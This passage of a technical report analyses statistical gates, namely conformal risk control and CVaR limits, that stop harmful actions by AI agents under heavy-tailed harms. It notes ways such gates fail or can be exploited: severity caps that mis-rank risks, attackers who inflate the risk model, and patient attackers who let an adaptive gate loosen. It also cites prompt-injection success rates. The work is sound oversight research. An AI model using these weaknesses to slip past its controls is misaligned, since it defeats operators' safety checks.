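A third assumption is that E[Lᵖ] is at most M, for some power p above 1 and some number M that the operator knows. Knowing only that this moment is finite is not enough, since every moment is finite in the two-valued example.

For p = 2, the assumption limits the probability of a loss of v or more to M/v². If M is 50,000 squared dollars, the probability per action is at most 1 in 2,000 for a loss of $10,000 or more, and at most 1 in 20 million for a loss of $1 million or more. The operator can therefore allow for very large losses, but must know that they become rare fast enough. Ten thousand calibration cases are too few to test whether a loss is as rare as 1 in 20 million.

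To use a second moment in CRC, the operator can cap each loss at some value c during calibration and set aside part of the budget for whatever lies above the cap. The excess L − c is never more than L²/(4c), because (L − 2c)² cannot be negative. The average excess is therefore at most M/(4c), and

E[loss on the new case] ≤ (budget for the capped loss) + M/(4c).

M has to hold for the agent without a gate, which is enough because tightening the gate never increases a loss. The capped loss has a ceiling of c, so its budget must be at least c/(n + 1) before the gate can run anything. A higher cap raises this minimum but lowers M/(4c). The best compromise is c = ½√(M(n + 1)), which makes the smallest total budget

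√(M/(n + 1)).

With M = 50,000 and a budget of $5, the cap is $5,000 and n + 1 has to be at least 2,000, which is also what a $10,000 ceiling would require. But halving the budget takes twice as much data with a known ceiling and four times as much with a known second moment. For p between 1 and 2, the smallest budget shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p), so if the operator can vouch only for a moment of order just above 1, more data lowers it very little.

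Ye, Qiu and colleagues make a similar trade-off in *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting* (2026), one of the few applications of CRC to heavy-tailed losses. Their system forecasts a level that financial losses should exceed only 2.5% of the time, along with the average loss beyond it. CRC raises both forecasts by the smallest amount that keeps a combined measure of how often and by how much losses exceed the level within a set limit. Because CRC needs a bounded loss, Ye and colleagues clip the size of each excess and allow separately for the part they cut off.

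Financial data are not exchangeable, because calm and turbulent periods cluster. Let D measure how far the data depart from exchangeability. For a bounded loss, the possible overshoot of the budget is proportional to D. When the loss is assumed only to have a finite p-th moment, Ye and colleagues get an overshoot of order D^((p−1)/p), so for p = 2, cutting D to a hundredth reduces the overshoot only to a tenth. In their tests on exchange rates, Bitcoin and other financial series, losses exceeded the forecast level 2.51% of the time. This is encouraging about how often large losses occur, but it doesn't test the moment assumption, which concerns losses that may be too rare to appear in the data.

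### When the normal approximation fails

Practitioners often skip these assumptions and use the normal approximation. For 90% confidence, the upper limit is then the sample average plus 1.28 times the sample standard deviation divided by √n. The central limit theorem justifies this for very large samples if the variance is finite, but it does not specify how large the sample must be. Budde and colleagues reviewed tools for checking formal models and found that many use such intervals, which are wrong more often than the tools claim.

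In 2021, Bates and colleagues tested the normal approximation on simulated losses without a ceiling. They used three families of distributions, each in a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed version with a mean of 1, and drew a million samples for each setting. The heavy-tailed versions included a log-normal loss whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, and the square of a t-distributed variable with 4 degrees of freedom. A 90% limit should be at or above the true mean in at least 90% of samples. The normal approximation came close to 90% for light tails, but Bates and colleagues write that it "drastically undercovers" for heavy ones. The Pinelis–Utev limit, with ρ estimated from each sample, reached 90% in these settings but was much looser. They recommend the normal approximation only for moderately large samples of losses that the user believes are light-tailed.

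In the log-normal case, half of the mean comes from the largest 2.3% of losses. A sample that happens to contain few of them has both a low average and a low standard deviation, so the margin is smallest when the average is furthest below the true mean.

The Pinelis–Utev limit with an estimated ρ worked for the squared t variable with 4 degrees of freedom, but the inequality gives no guarantee there, because the variable has infinite variance and no finite ρ is correct. The limit worked because samples of this size usually contain some large losses, which raise the estimate of ρ. A rare catastrophe, by contrast, is usually missing from the sample. In the two-valued example, the sample average and standard deviation are both zero in 90% of samples, and the normal approximation then gives an upper limit of $0 on expected harm.

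## Heavy-tailed catastrophes and the case for capping severity

An operator who doesn't know the worst possible loss can still choose a cap c and count every larger loss as c. CRC then works with B = c, and the obstacle that Bahadur and Savage found for unbounded losses no longer applies. But the guarantee bounds only the average capped loss. This limitation matters more when losses above the cap make up more of the true average, and for wars, data breaches and nuclear accidents they may make up most of it.

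### What a cap leaves out

Every loss is the sum of its capped part and its excess over the cap, so

E[L] = E[min(L, c)] + E[max(L − c, 0)].

CRC can limit the first term. The second term is the probability that a loss exceeds c, multiplied by the average amount by which such losses exceed c.

Suppose harm follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, so that P(L > x) = x^(−a) for every x above 1. If the tail index a is greater than 1, the mean is a/(a − 1) and the average excess is c^(1−a)/(a − 1). With a cap of one million:

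| Tail index | Mean | Counted under the cap | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.999999 | 0.000001 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.998 | 0.002 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | Infinite | 14.8 | Infinite |
| 0.7 | Infinite | 208 | Infinite |

At a tail index of 2, the cap has almost no effect on the mean. At 1.1, only one harm in 4 million exceeds the cap, yet the excess makes up nearly a quarter of the mean. Reducing that share to 1% would take a cap of about 4 × 10¹⁹. At an index of 1 or below, the expected excess is infinite under any cap, and the mean of the capped harm keeps growing as the cap rises.

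The earlier allowance of M/(4c) for harm above a cap does not help here because it requires a finite second moment, which Pareto-distributed harm has only if its index is above 2.

Suppose one in 10,000 of an office agent's actions leaks customer data, each leak costs at least $1,000, and the costs have a tail index of 0.7 up to a limit of $1 billion. The true expected harm is $20.80 per action, but capping severity at $1 million lowers the calculated figure to $2.41, which is within a $5 budget.

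### How heavy the tails of real harms are

Researchers have estimated tail indices for several kinds of disaster. Some report ξ = 1/a, and others report the exponent of the probability density, a + 1. The figures below are all converted to a.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 armed conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated an index of about 0.67. Many of the death tolls are little more than guesses. The usual figure of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated the estimate 100,000 times, each time randomly removing up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold. The index stayed below 1 in over 99% of these samples.

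*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers a shorter period with better records. It uses battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law with an index of 0.53 fits the 51 largest wars.

Researchers have long disputed whether large wars have become less likely since 1945. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and 62% of them had as few large wars as the real world had between 1940 and 2003. The calm would have to last about another century to be statistically distinguishable from chance. He adds that there is real evidence for forces that make war less likely, and that 95 wars are too few for a powerful test. Still, with a tail this heavy, decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the danger has fallen, and the same is true of an operator's few quiet years of agent logs.

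In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 incidents in which organisations lost control of personal identity records. Among breaches of more than about 70,000 records, the tail index is 0.7, give or take 0.1. With an index this low, doubling the number of breaches typically multiplies the total number of records exposed by about 2.7, because a larger sample is more likely to include an enormous breach. An organisation with ten times as many employees has worst cases about 20 times as large. A small company's agent therefore has a natural ceiling, at least on the number of records it can leak.

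The evidence on financial losses is less settled than the evidence on stolen records. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, applied extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations, to actual costs from a database of operational losses to separate everyday cyber risks from extreme ones. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed complaints to the French Gendarmerie and found a heavy tail with a finite mean. Neither data source is a random sample of attacks. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German organisations* criticises earlier work, including that of Eling and Wirfs, for relying on public databases whose completeness nobody can check. If small losses go unreported, or large ones attract extra attention, the estimated tail index can be too high or too low.

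*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) gives a dollar cost for each of 174 nuclear accidents, counting property damage, clean-up, lost output and $6 million for each death. For accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the estimated tail index is about 0.55. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage in the database.

The nuclear record also shows that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median damage fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety systems may suppress moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. They also found that the four largest releases of radiation were bigger than a power law fitted to the smaller releases would predict. Extrapolating from ordinary accidents can therefore understate the worst ones, even with a heavy-tailed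 model.

The nuclear industry's own severity scale, the International Nuclear Event Scale, is capped at level 7. Damage rises fairly regularly with the level, and if that pattern continued past 7, Fukushima would fall between levels 10 and 11. Scoring it as an ordinary level 7 event would understate its cost by a factor of about 35.

### Bounded harms with averages that samples miss

A tail index below 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for war deaths because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb accept this, but claim that the limit is so far above any recorded death toll that the data look exactly as they would without one. The true mean is finite, but most samples lack the events that contribute most to it.

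To estimate this mean, they stretch the scale of deaths so that the world population H moves to infinity. If m is the smallest death toll under study, a toll of y becomes

z = m − H · log((H − y)/(H − m)).

For tolls far below H, z is almost equal to y, so the historical data barely change. Cirillo and Taleb fit a power-law tail to the stretched values, for which an unlimited tail is valid, and then convert the result back to deaths. They call the resulting average the shadow mean. For conflicts that would kill more than 145,000 people at today's population, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths and the sample mean is 17.7 million. Without the adjustment for population, the shadow mean is between 1.6 and 7.5 times the sample mean, depending on the threshold.

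These estimates rely on knowing H. Raising it from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, and the world's population is known to within a few per cent. Ceilings on financial harm are much less certain. If the plausible ceilings for a cyberattack differed by a factor of 1,000, the mean at the same index would differ by a factor of about 13.

In a later paper, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC and estimated an index of 0.62. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths and the sample mean is 13.9 million. Only about 25 epidemics were that large, so the index estimate is imprecise. An index of 1.7, which implies a finite mean even without a population limit, is within two standard errors.

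Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, shows that a log-normal distribution, whose moments are all finite, fits the same 72 epidemics about as well. Synthetic log-normal data also reproduce the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb took as signs of an infinite mean, such as a largest event that never shrinks to a small share of the total. A power law fits the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but the log-normal fits significantly better once smaller ones are included. The power-law index also keeps rising with the threshold, which should not happen if the tail follows a power law.

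Corral's objection to the infinite mean is persuasive, but even with deaths capped at the 2020 world population, his fitted log-normal has a mean of about 14 million deaths per epidemic, almost three times the sample mean of 4.9 million. Without the cap, the mean is about 25 million, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Whether the mean is infinite matters for the mathematics, but for someone setting a cap, it matters more that in both models much of the average comes from epidemics deadlier than any in the record.

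### No tail index for AI incidents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a tail index for the size of harms from AI incidents. The data do not yet allow one. Estimating a tail index requires amounts of harm, but the MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity in levels, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats as a ranking. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gave numerical weights to the severity of autonomous-vehicle incidents, but 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial", which is far too few to show the shape of a tail.

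*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups news reports in several languages into incidents and labels each incident's severity, but these labels are also classes rather than amounts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) does study tails, but of risk scores rather than harm. The score in this case is the probability that a model's reply to a toxic prompt begins with an offensive word. Schwarzer and Niekum extended a line through the highest scores in a small test set to predict the highest score in a larger one, and the prediction was too low for all eleven models. This result doesn't measure how much harm failures cause, but it is a reason to be careful when extrapolating from a test set that lacks some rare kind of input.

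Insurers have the strongest reason to want an estimate, but they lack the records to make one. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that AI agents have no history of settled claims yet, so they derive losses from documented rules and simulated customers. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) takes a loss distribution from older machinery and adds a small probability of a heavy-tailed failure. Experts can use their judgement to set both that probability and the weight of the tail until data are available.

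In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see signs that the tail is getting heavier. Incidents per unit of use seem to be falling, but the worst incidents have become more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. They say losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control extreme risks. This forecast is based on a few prominent cases, and lawsuits can also grow for legal reasons.

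Insurance contracts routinely cap the insurer's losses. In the formula that Xu and colleagues use, a policy with deductible D and limit C pays min(max(S − D, 0), C) on a loss of S, before subtracting any share that the customer keeps. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. A cap makes sense for an insurer because it loses nothing more once its payout reaches the limit. But when an operator caps the severity scores in a gate, customers and the public still bear any harm above the cap.

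### The dismal theorem

Economists who study climate change have argued at length about averages that depend on catastrophes nobody has seen. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman considered how much consumption society should give up today to have one more unit for certain in the future. Write C for future consumption as a multiple of today's, and Y for its logarithm. His argument has four premises:

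1. Consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero, so Y has no lower limit.
2. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less, without limit. In the standard model its value is C^(−η), which equals e^(−ηY). With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
3. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary, and the available data are limited. If Y is normal with an unknown spread, averaging over the possible spreads gives a Student-t distribution, whose tails shrink only like a power of Y.
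4. Society should maximise expected welfare, which includes every outcome in the tail.

The amount society should give up is then proportional to E[e^(−ηY)]. As Y falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability density shrinks much more slowly. With η = 2 and a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, going from Y = −20 to Y = −40 multiplies the value by about 2 × 10¹⁷ and divides the density by only about 2,000. The expectation is therefore infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the expectation remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

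Weitzman avoided the conclusion that society should give up everything by adding a parameter that stops consumption from falling to zero. He compared this parameter to the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation as a whole. With the parameter, the amount society should give up is finite, but it grows without limit as the parameter does. The parameter has the same role as the ceiling B in CRC.

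William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He rejects the second condition because it implies that society would spend almost any amount to remove a vanishingly small risk of ruin. People actually accept small risks of death for modest benefits, for example when they drive to work.

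The numbers support his objection. At Y = −20, consumption would be two billionths of today's level. Nobody could survive on that, so the infinite expectation comes from differences between outcomes in which everyone is dead.

Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) also rejects the second premise. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, the expectation is finite however heavy the tail. Pindyck adds that a thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one.

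A gate with capped severity can produce the same reversal. For example, one harm may be exactly $100 while another follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 and an index of 0.7, whose mean is infinite without a cap. The Pareto harm seems milder under a cap of $10,000, where it averages about $50, but worse under a cap of $1 million, where it averages $208.

Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that an infinite answer comes from an implausible premise. Weitzman's point about sensitivity still holds, because a limit makes the answer finite without showing what the limit should be. We cannot determine the limit from data, since it concerns outcomes that have not occurred.

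How much the choice matters depends on the tail. For a Pareto harm with an index of 2, raising the cap from one million to one billion changes the average by about one millionth of a unit. With an index of 1.1, the average rises from 8.5 to 9.7. With an index of 0.55, it becomes about 22 times as large. The nuclear estimates illustrate this with real damage figures. Wheatley and colleagues put expected damage at about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and at $5.5 billion if one could be ten times as bad. (By my calculation, their formula with an index of 0.55 gives about $4 billion for the second figure, which is still a large difference.)

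An operator who sets a cap by judgement should therefore calibrate the gate under several caps. If the threshold hardly changes, the exact cap is unimportant. If it changes a lot, the cap determines the result, and someone with no stake in a permissive gate should choose it, because the operator has an incentive to understate B.

### Whether badness itself has a limit

The world's population limits how many people a disaster can kill, but people disagree about whether there is also a limit to how bad a disaster can be. Someone who counts all the people who would have lived in later centuries may see no clear limit. Others think that badness levels off as the harm grows.

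Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that both positions have uncomfortable consequences. They mostly discuss gains, but their reasoning also applies to harms. If a disaster is certain to happen, reducing its probability by a tenth of a per cent and making it ten times as bad seems to be a change for the worse. After 20,000 such steps, the probability is about 2 in a billion and the disaster is 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as bad.

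If every step is a change for the worse, then the remote possibility at the end is worse than the certain disaster at the start, and one should accept the certain disaster to avoid it. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this consequence reckless. They call a theory timid if it says that at some step the tiny reduction in probability outweighs the tenfold increase in harm. The only other option is to deny that "worse than" is transitive, so that each step could be for the worse without the last outcome being worse than the first.

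Uncapped expected harm is reckless. Capped harm is timid, because once a disaster reaches the cap, any reduction in its probability outweighs any increase in its size. A less abrupt scale does not avoid the problem. Suppose the score for a harm of x dollars is

B · x/(x + B), with B = $1 million.

A larger harm always has a higher score, but a loss of $1 trillion scores less than $1,000 above a loss of $1 billion. Every bounded scale must eventually flatten out like this. An operator can therefore use convex scores to express aversion to large accidents only up to some point, beyond which the scale must give additional harm less weight.

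Another common suggestion is to ignore very small probabilities, such as those below one in a billion, which would stop remote possibilities from dominating. But small risks add up over many actions, so the rule would have to apply to the whole deployment. Even then, it would depend on how finely someone divides a threat into separate scenarios.

### What each answer does to a gate

If severity has no limit, no finite B is high enough, so CRC cannot let any action run. An operator could instead drop CRC and stop the actions with the highest estimated expected harm, but the gate's decisions would then depend on the least reliable numbers in the risk model. A one in a trillion chance of a harm valued at 10¹⁸ dollars has an expected cost of $1 million, so the gate would stop an action with that risk before it stopped a theft of $10,000 that was certain to happen. If the chance were one in a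 quadrillion, the expected cost would be only $1,000, and no calibration set can distinguish the two probabilities. An attacker who can influence the risk model could also block useful work by making ordinary actions appear to carry a tiny chance of an enormous disaster.

With a cap, the gate works and the guesses matter less, but the gate can stop actions in a badly wrong order. Suppose one action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $1 million, and another has a 1 in 2,000 chance of costing $1 billion. Under a cap of $1 million, their expected scores are $1,000 and $500. A gate that ranks actions by these scores stops the first action before the second, although the second has 500 times the uncapped expected harm.

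Raising the cap to $1 billion corrects the order, but it also raises the minimum number of calibration cases for a $5 budget from about 200,000 to 200 million. The operator can avoid this increase by keeping the lower cap in the loss and using the $1 billion figure only in the risk score, which ranks actions. The gate then stops the billion-dollar risk first. The guarantee still holds because CRC is valid for any risk score, but it does not cover the part of a loss above the cap.

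Any statement of the guarantee should therefore include the cap. An operator could truthfully say that expected harm is at most $5 per action when any incident above $1 million is counted as $1 million.

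## Controlling the worst outcomes directly

A cap makes CRC usable by leaving the largest harms out of the average. Other methods leave out the small harms and limit the average loss in only the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. They suit an operator who fears a disaster more than frequent minor errors.

### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share 1 − β of cases, so with β = 0.9 it is the average over the worst tenth. (This β is unrelated to the normalised harm budget, which the report called β earlier.) The value at risk is the loss at which that worst tenth begins. Banks and energy traders often prefer CVaR because a limit on the value at risk alone would not restrict how bad the cases beyond it can be.

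Suppose 80 of 100 agent runs cost nothing, 15 cost $100, four cost $1,000 and one costs $10,000. The mean is $155 per run. The worst ten runs are the $10,000 run, the four $1,000 runs and five of the $100 runs, so the CVaR at β = 0.9 is $14,500/10 = $1,450.

In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that gives the same number without sorting the cases:

CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

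Here t is a guess at where the tail begins, and a wrong guess always gives a number that is too high. In the example, t = $100 gives the correct $1,450, while t = $0 gives $1,550 and t = $1,000 gives $1,900. Raising t by $1 adds $1 to the first term and subtracts P(L > t)/(1 − β) dollars from the second. This lowers the total while the share of cases with losses above t exceeds 1 − β, so the minimum is at the edge of the tail.

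### Extending CRC to the tail

CRC bounds an expected loss, whereas CVaR depends on which cases happen to be in the tail. Angelopoulos and colleagues left the control of CVaR as an open question in their original paper. Yeh and colleagues answered it by fixing t before calibration and running CRC on a transformed loss,

Zᵢ(λ) = t + max(Lᵢ(λ) − t, 0) / (1 − β).

If more caution never raises Lᵢ, it never raises Zᵢ either. If the original loss is at most B, Z is at most t + (B − t)/(1 − β). CRC then keeps the expected value of Z within the limit α. By the formula, the CVaR is no higher than this expected value, so it is also within α.

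The same argument covers a wider family called optimized certainty equivalents, which replace max(L − t, 0)/(1 − β) with another convex, nondecreasing function of L − t. If that function is L − t itself, the result is the expected loss. An exponential function gives the entropic risk, which puts increasing weight on larger losses without a sharp cutoff for the tail.

The proof treats t as fixed, so the operator must not choose it using the calibration data. Yeh and colleagues recommend setting it on separate data, such as the training set. If t is chosen poorly, the guarantee still holds, but the system is more conservative than necessary.

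The transformed ceiling is up to 1/(1 − β) times the original, and CRC has to add it to account for the unseen case. Suppose an office agent's worst error costs $10,000 and the operator wants the worst 1% of actions to average at most $500. With t = 0, the ceiling on Z is $1 million, so the gate can't let any action run with fewer than 1,999 calibration cases. With t = $100, errors of up to $100 no longer count, but the minimum rises to 2,474 cases.

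### When a catastrophe is rarer than the tail

The figure of 1,999 cases is familiar, because a $5 limit on the mean requires exactly as many. Putting t = 0 in the formula shows why. For losses that are never negative,

CVaR ≤ E[L] / (1 − β),

and the two sides are equal whenever harm occurs in no more than a share 1 − β of cases. The worst cases then include every harmful one, and harmless cases fill the rest of the tail. Averaging over the worst 1% instead of all cases simply multiplies the mean by 100.

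The four patterns of harm compared earlier, each with a mean of $5 per action, have these CVaRs:

| Size of each loss | How often | CVaR at β = 0.99 | CVaR at β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Every action | $5 | $5 |
| $100 | 1 in 20 | $100 | $100 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $500 | $10,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | $500 | $50,000 |

At β = 0.99, CVaR separates duplicate orders from thefts, but it weights a $10,000 theft against a $1,000,000 disaster exactly as the mean does. For harms this rare, a $500 limit on CVaR is equivalent to a $5 limit on the mean. An operator who switched from the mean to CVaR and kept the limit at $5 would gain protection only because the equivalent limit on the mean had fallen to five cents.

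A higher β does separate the last two rows. With β = 0.9999 and a limit of $10,000, the operator would accept the thefts and reject the disasters. But with a ceiling of $1,000,000, CRC would need at least 999,999 calibration cases before it could allow any action to run. The limit would also permit a $10,000 loss on every action, because the average of the worst cases would still be $10,000. An operator who limits CVaR should therefore also limit the mean.

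CVaR is more informative when each case includes many actions, because harm is then less rare. Over a deployment of 100,000 independent actions, the thefts and the disasters have the same expected total loss, but in the worst tenth of deployments the total averages about $630,000 for the thefts and $2.1 million for the disasters. But few operators have enough past deployments to calibrate on.

It also matters whether the tail is across cases or within a single case. Conformal Severity Control, the method in Gu and colleagues' medication study, can average over the worst-matched quarter of each patient's drugs, but it then takes an ordinary mean over patients. That mean can stay low even when a small group of patients has very bad medication lists.

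### A battery that trades electricity

Yeh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated battery that buys and sells electricity. A model predicts the next 24 hours of prices, an optimiser plans the trades, and a factor between 0 and 1 scales them down. The loss is the money lost on a day's trading. On profitable days, larger trades reduce the loss instead of raising it, which would normally violate the conditions of CRC. This doesn't matter here, because the loss on those days stays below t whatever the factor, so its excess over t is always zero.

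The tail loss averaged less than its limit in all nine combinations of three limits and three values of β. The score in the table is mostly trading profit, minus penalties for battery wear and for deviating from half charge. The third column is the limit multiplied by 1 − β, which is the equivalent limit on the mean loss when losses are rare.

| Share of days in the tail | Limit on their average loss | Equivalent limit on the mean | Average score |
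|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 21.3 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 21.5 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.0 |

The top two rows have almost the same score because t was close to zero in both, so CVaR control amounted to a limit on the mean. In the last row, the best t was about 4. Losing days were common enough there for the method to ignore small losses, and it earned about twice as much as would be expected from a limit on the mean.

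Yeh and colleagues set the ceiling for full-size trades at 100 because no loss in the training and validation sets was larger. As with any ceiling taken from observed losses, a later loss could exceed it, in which case the guarantee may not hold.

CRC only moves a threshold along a fixed ranking, but conformal risk training improves the model itself. It splits each batch of training data in two, calibrates the threshold on one half and measures performance on the other. It then adjusts the model, accounting for how each change would move the threshold. This raised the battery's average score by 7% to 23% at the same tail limits. In a separate test on images of gut polyps, it cut the false alarm rate by 23% to 42% while keeping the average share of missed pixels within its limit. The operator still has to calibrate the finished model on fresh data.

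### One calibration set at a time

Like ordinary CRC, this extension has a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, measured how often the guarantee fails for a single calibration set. They used 1,781 polyp images and set a 20% limit on the average share of missed pixels in the worst tenth of images. In each of 1,000 trials, they chose t on 200 images, calibrated on another 800 and tested on the rest.

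Yeh and colleagues' method met the limit in only 65% of trials. Huang and colleagues instead apply the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas betting bound to the transformed loss, so that the limit holds with a chosen probability over calibration sets. With a target of 80%, their version met the limit in 83% of trials, and the median marked area rose modestly, from 7.98 to 8.45 times the size of the true polyp. Both areas are large because the threshold has to work for the hardest images. For the entropic risk, the success rate rose from 58% to 93%, but the marked area grew from 1.74 to 2.74 times the polyp's size.

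The improvement in reliability is useful to an operator who calibrates once. It does not change the inequality between CVaR and the mean, so it offers no extra help with a catastrophe missing from the calibration data.

### Toxic replies from language models

CVaR suits toxicity better than theft, because toxicity scores run from 0 to 1 and many prompts lead to at least mildly toxic replies. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a filter for toxic replies. The language model writes several replies to each prompt, and the filter keeps those whose machine-rated toxicity is below a cut-off. The loss for the prompt is the highest human toxicity rating among the kept replies, or zero if none are kept. CVaR is then the average loss over the worst share of prompts.

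The method estimates the CVaR from the calibration prompts and adds a margin based on the estimate's standard error. It then chooses the loosest cut-off for which this total is within the limit at that cut-off and at every stricter one. The method is valid even if the machine ratings agree poorly with the human ones, in which case the filter only rejects more replies.

The test used Llama 2 7B and 10,000 prompts, with 60% of them for calibration. Collecting real human ratings would have been expensive, so a standard toxicity model stood in for the human rater, and a version retrained on biased data served as the machine rater. The method kept the CVaR within its limits for the worst half, quarter and tenth of test prompts. When the two raters agreed more closely, Llama 2 had to write fewer replies before one passed.

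The guarantee becomes exact only as the number of prompts grows. Chen and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives that hold at any sample size, and both were much more conservative. One must allow for the possibility that the calibration data lack the worst prompts. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, it treats the top 1.75% of prompts as if they had the maximum score of 1, so its bound for the worst tenth can't fall below 0.175. This minimum rises as the tail gets narrower.

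The large-sample argument is weaker for an agent. Its proof assumes that losses vary continuously, but most actions do exactly zero harm. The standard error is also calculated from the observed tail, which at β = 0.999 contains only six of 6,000 cases. If none of those six is a catastrophe, neither the estimate nor its margin of error will account for one.

### Adjusting the gate as conditions change

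The same four researchers later removed the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold after every case. Their method keeps a running estimate c of where the tail begins. After each case with loss R, it calculates

c + max(R − c, 0) / (1 − β).

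The method tightens the threshold in proportion to the difference if the result is above the limit α, and loosens it if the result is below α. It also moves c towards the value that would have minimised the formula over all past cases.

Suppose β = 0.85, the limit is 0.1, c is 0.05 and the step size is 0.05. A loss of 0.8 gives 0.05 + 0.75/0.15 = 5.05, so the threshold tightens by 0.05 × (5.05 − 0.1), or about 0.25. A harmless case gives 0.05 and loosens the threshold by 0.0025. If c stays the same, it takes 99 harmless cases to undo that tightening. The update uses only losses that occurred, so the operator never has to guess what a stopped action would have done.

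After T cases, the CVaR of the realised losses exceeds α by at most a constant divided by √T, for any sequence of bounded losses, even one that an adversary chooses. However, the constant is large. With the settings above, the bound on the excess is about 0.16 after 10,000 cases, which is more than α itself. At β = 0.99, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible loss, for more than six million cases.

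The experimental results were much better than these worst-case figures. In one experiment, prompts drew increasingly toxic replies from Llama 3.2-3B, either gradually or in sudden jumps, but the CVaR of the worst 15% stayed close to its limit of 0.1. A fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 cases was far too cautious. In another experiment, the method divided money between US shares and ten-year government bonds from 1991 to 2025, with a 1% limit on the average loss over the worst 15% of days. It cut its shareholding most around the 2008 financial crisis and in the turbulence that began in 2020. The average tail loss rose modestly in such periods but remained near 1% overall.

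This kind of control is reactive, so it suits harms that an operator can survive and learn from. It tightens the gate after a disastrous payment has gone out. A long calm period also loosens the gate, which makes a patient attacker more likely to succeed.

### A tail budget for an agent's workflow

An agent can also estimate the tail before it acts. At every step, *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, whose running budget for a workflow came up earlier, samples several possible outcomes of the proposed action and scores the loss from each with a set of rules and a model judge. It then takes a weighted average of the largest losses, with the most weight on the worst. If this average exceeds what remains of the budget, the system rejects the action and asks the agent for another. After a few failed attempts, it ends the workflow.

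In tests with four language models on one security benchmark, the method cut the average success rate of attacks from 77% to 45% when the attacker wrote the prompt, and from 49% to 30% when the attack was hidden in content the agent read. Replacing the tail measure with a plain average made attacks succeed more often for every model. With GPT-5.2, for example, the success rate of attacks through the prompt rose from 48% to 78%. Part of this gap may arise because an average lets more actions through than a tail measure at the same budget.

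The method has no statistical guarantee like CRC's, and it can only weigh outcomes that appear in its samples. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous outcome, 20 samples will miss it 98% of the time. Spectral risks are averages that give increasing weight to outcomes further into the tail. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Kazemi Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) develops distribution-free guarantees for tail-focused risks of this type. Such guarantees would still depend on calibration cases that represent the dangerous ones.

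### Separate limits for severe errors

In the study of Texas car crashes, an average over all drivers could be low even if the system missed most of the deaths. One remedy is to leave the harmless cases out of the calculation. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) limit the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action, such as sending a patient with melanoma to routine follow-up. The number of healthy patients does not affect this share.

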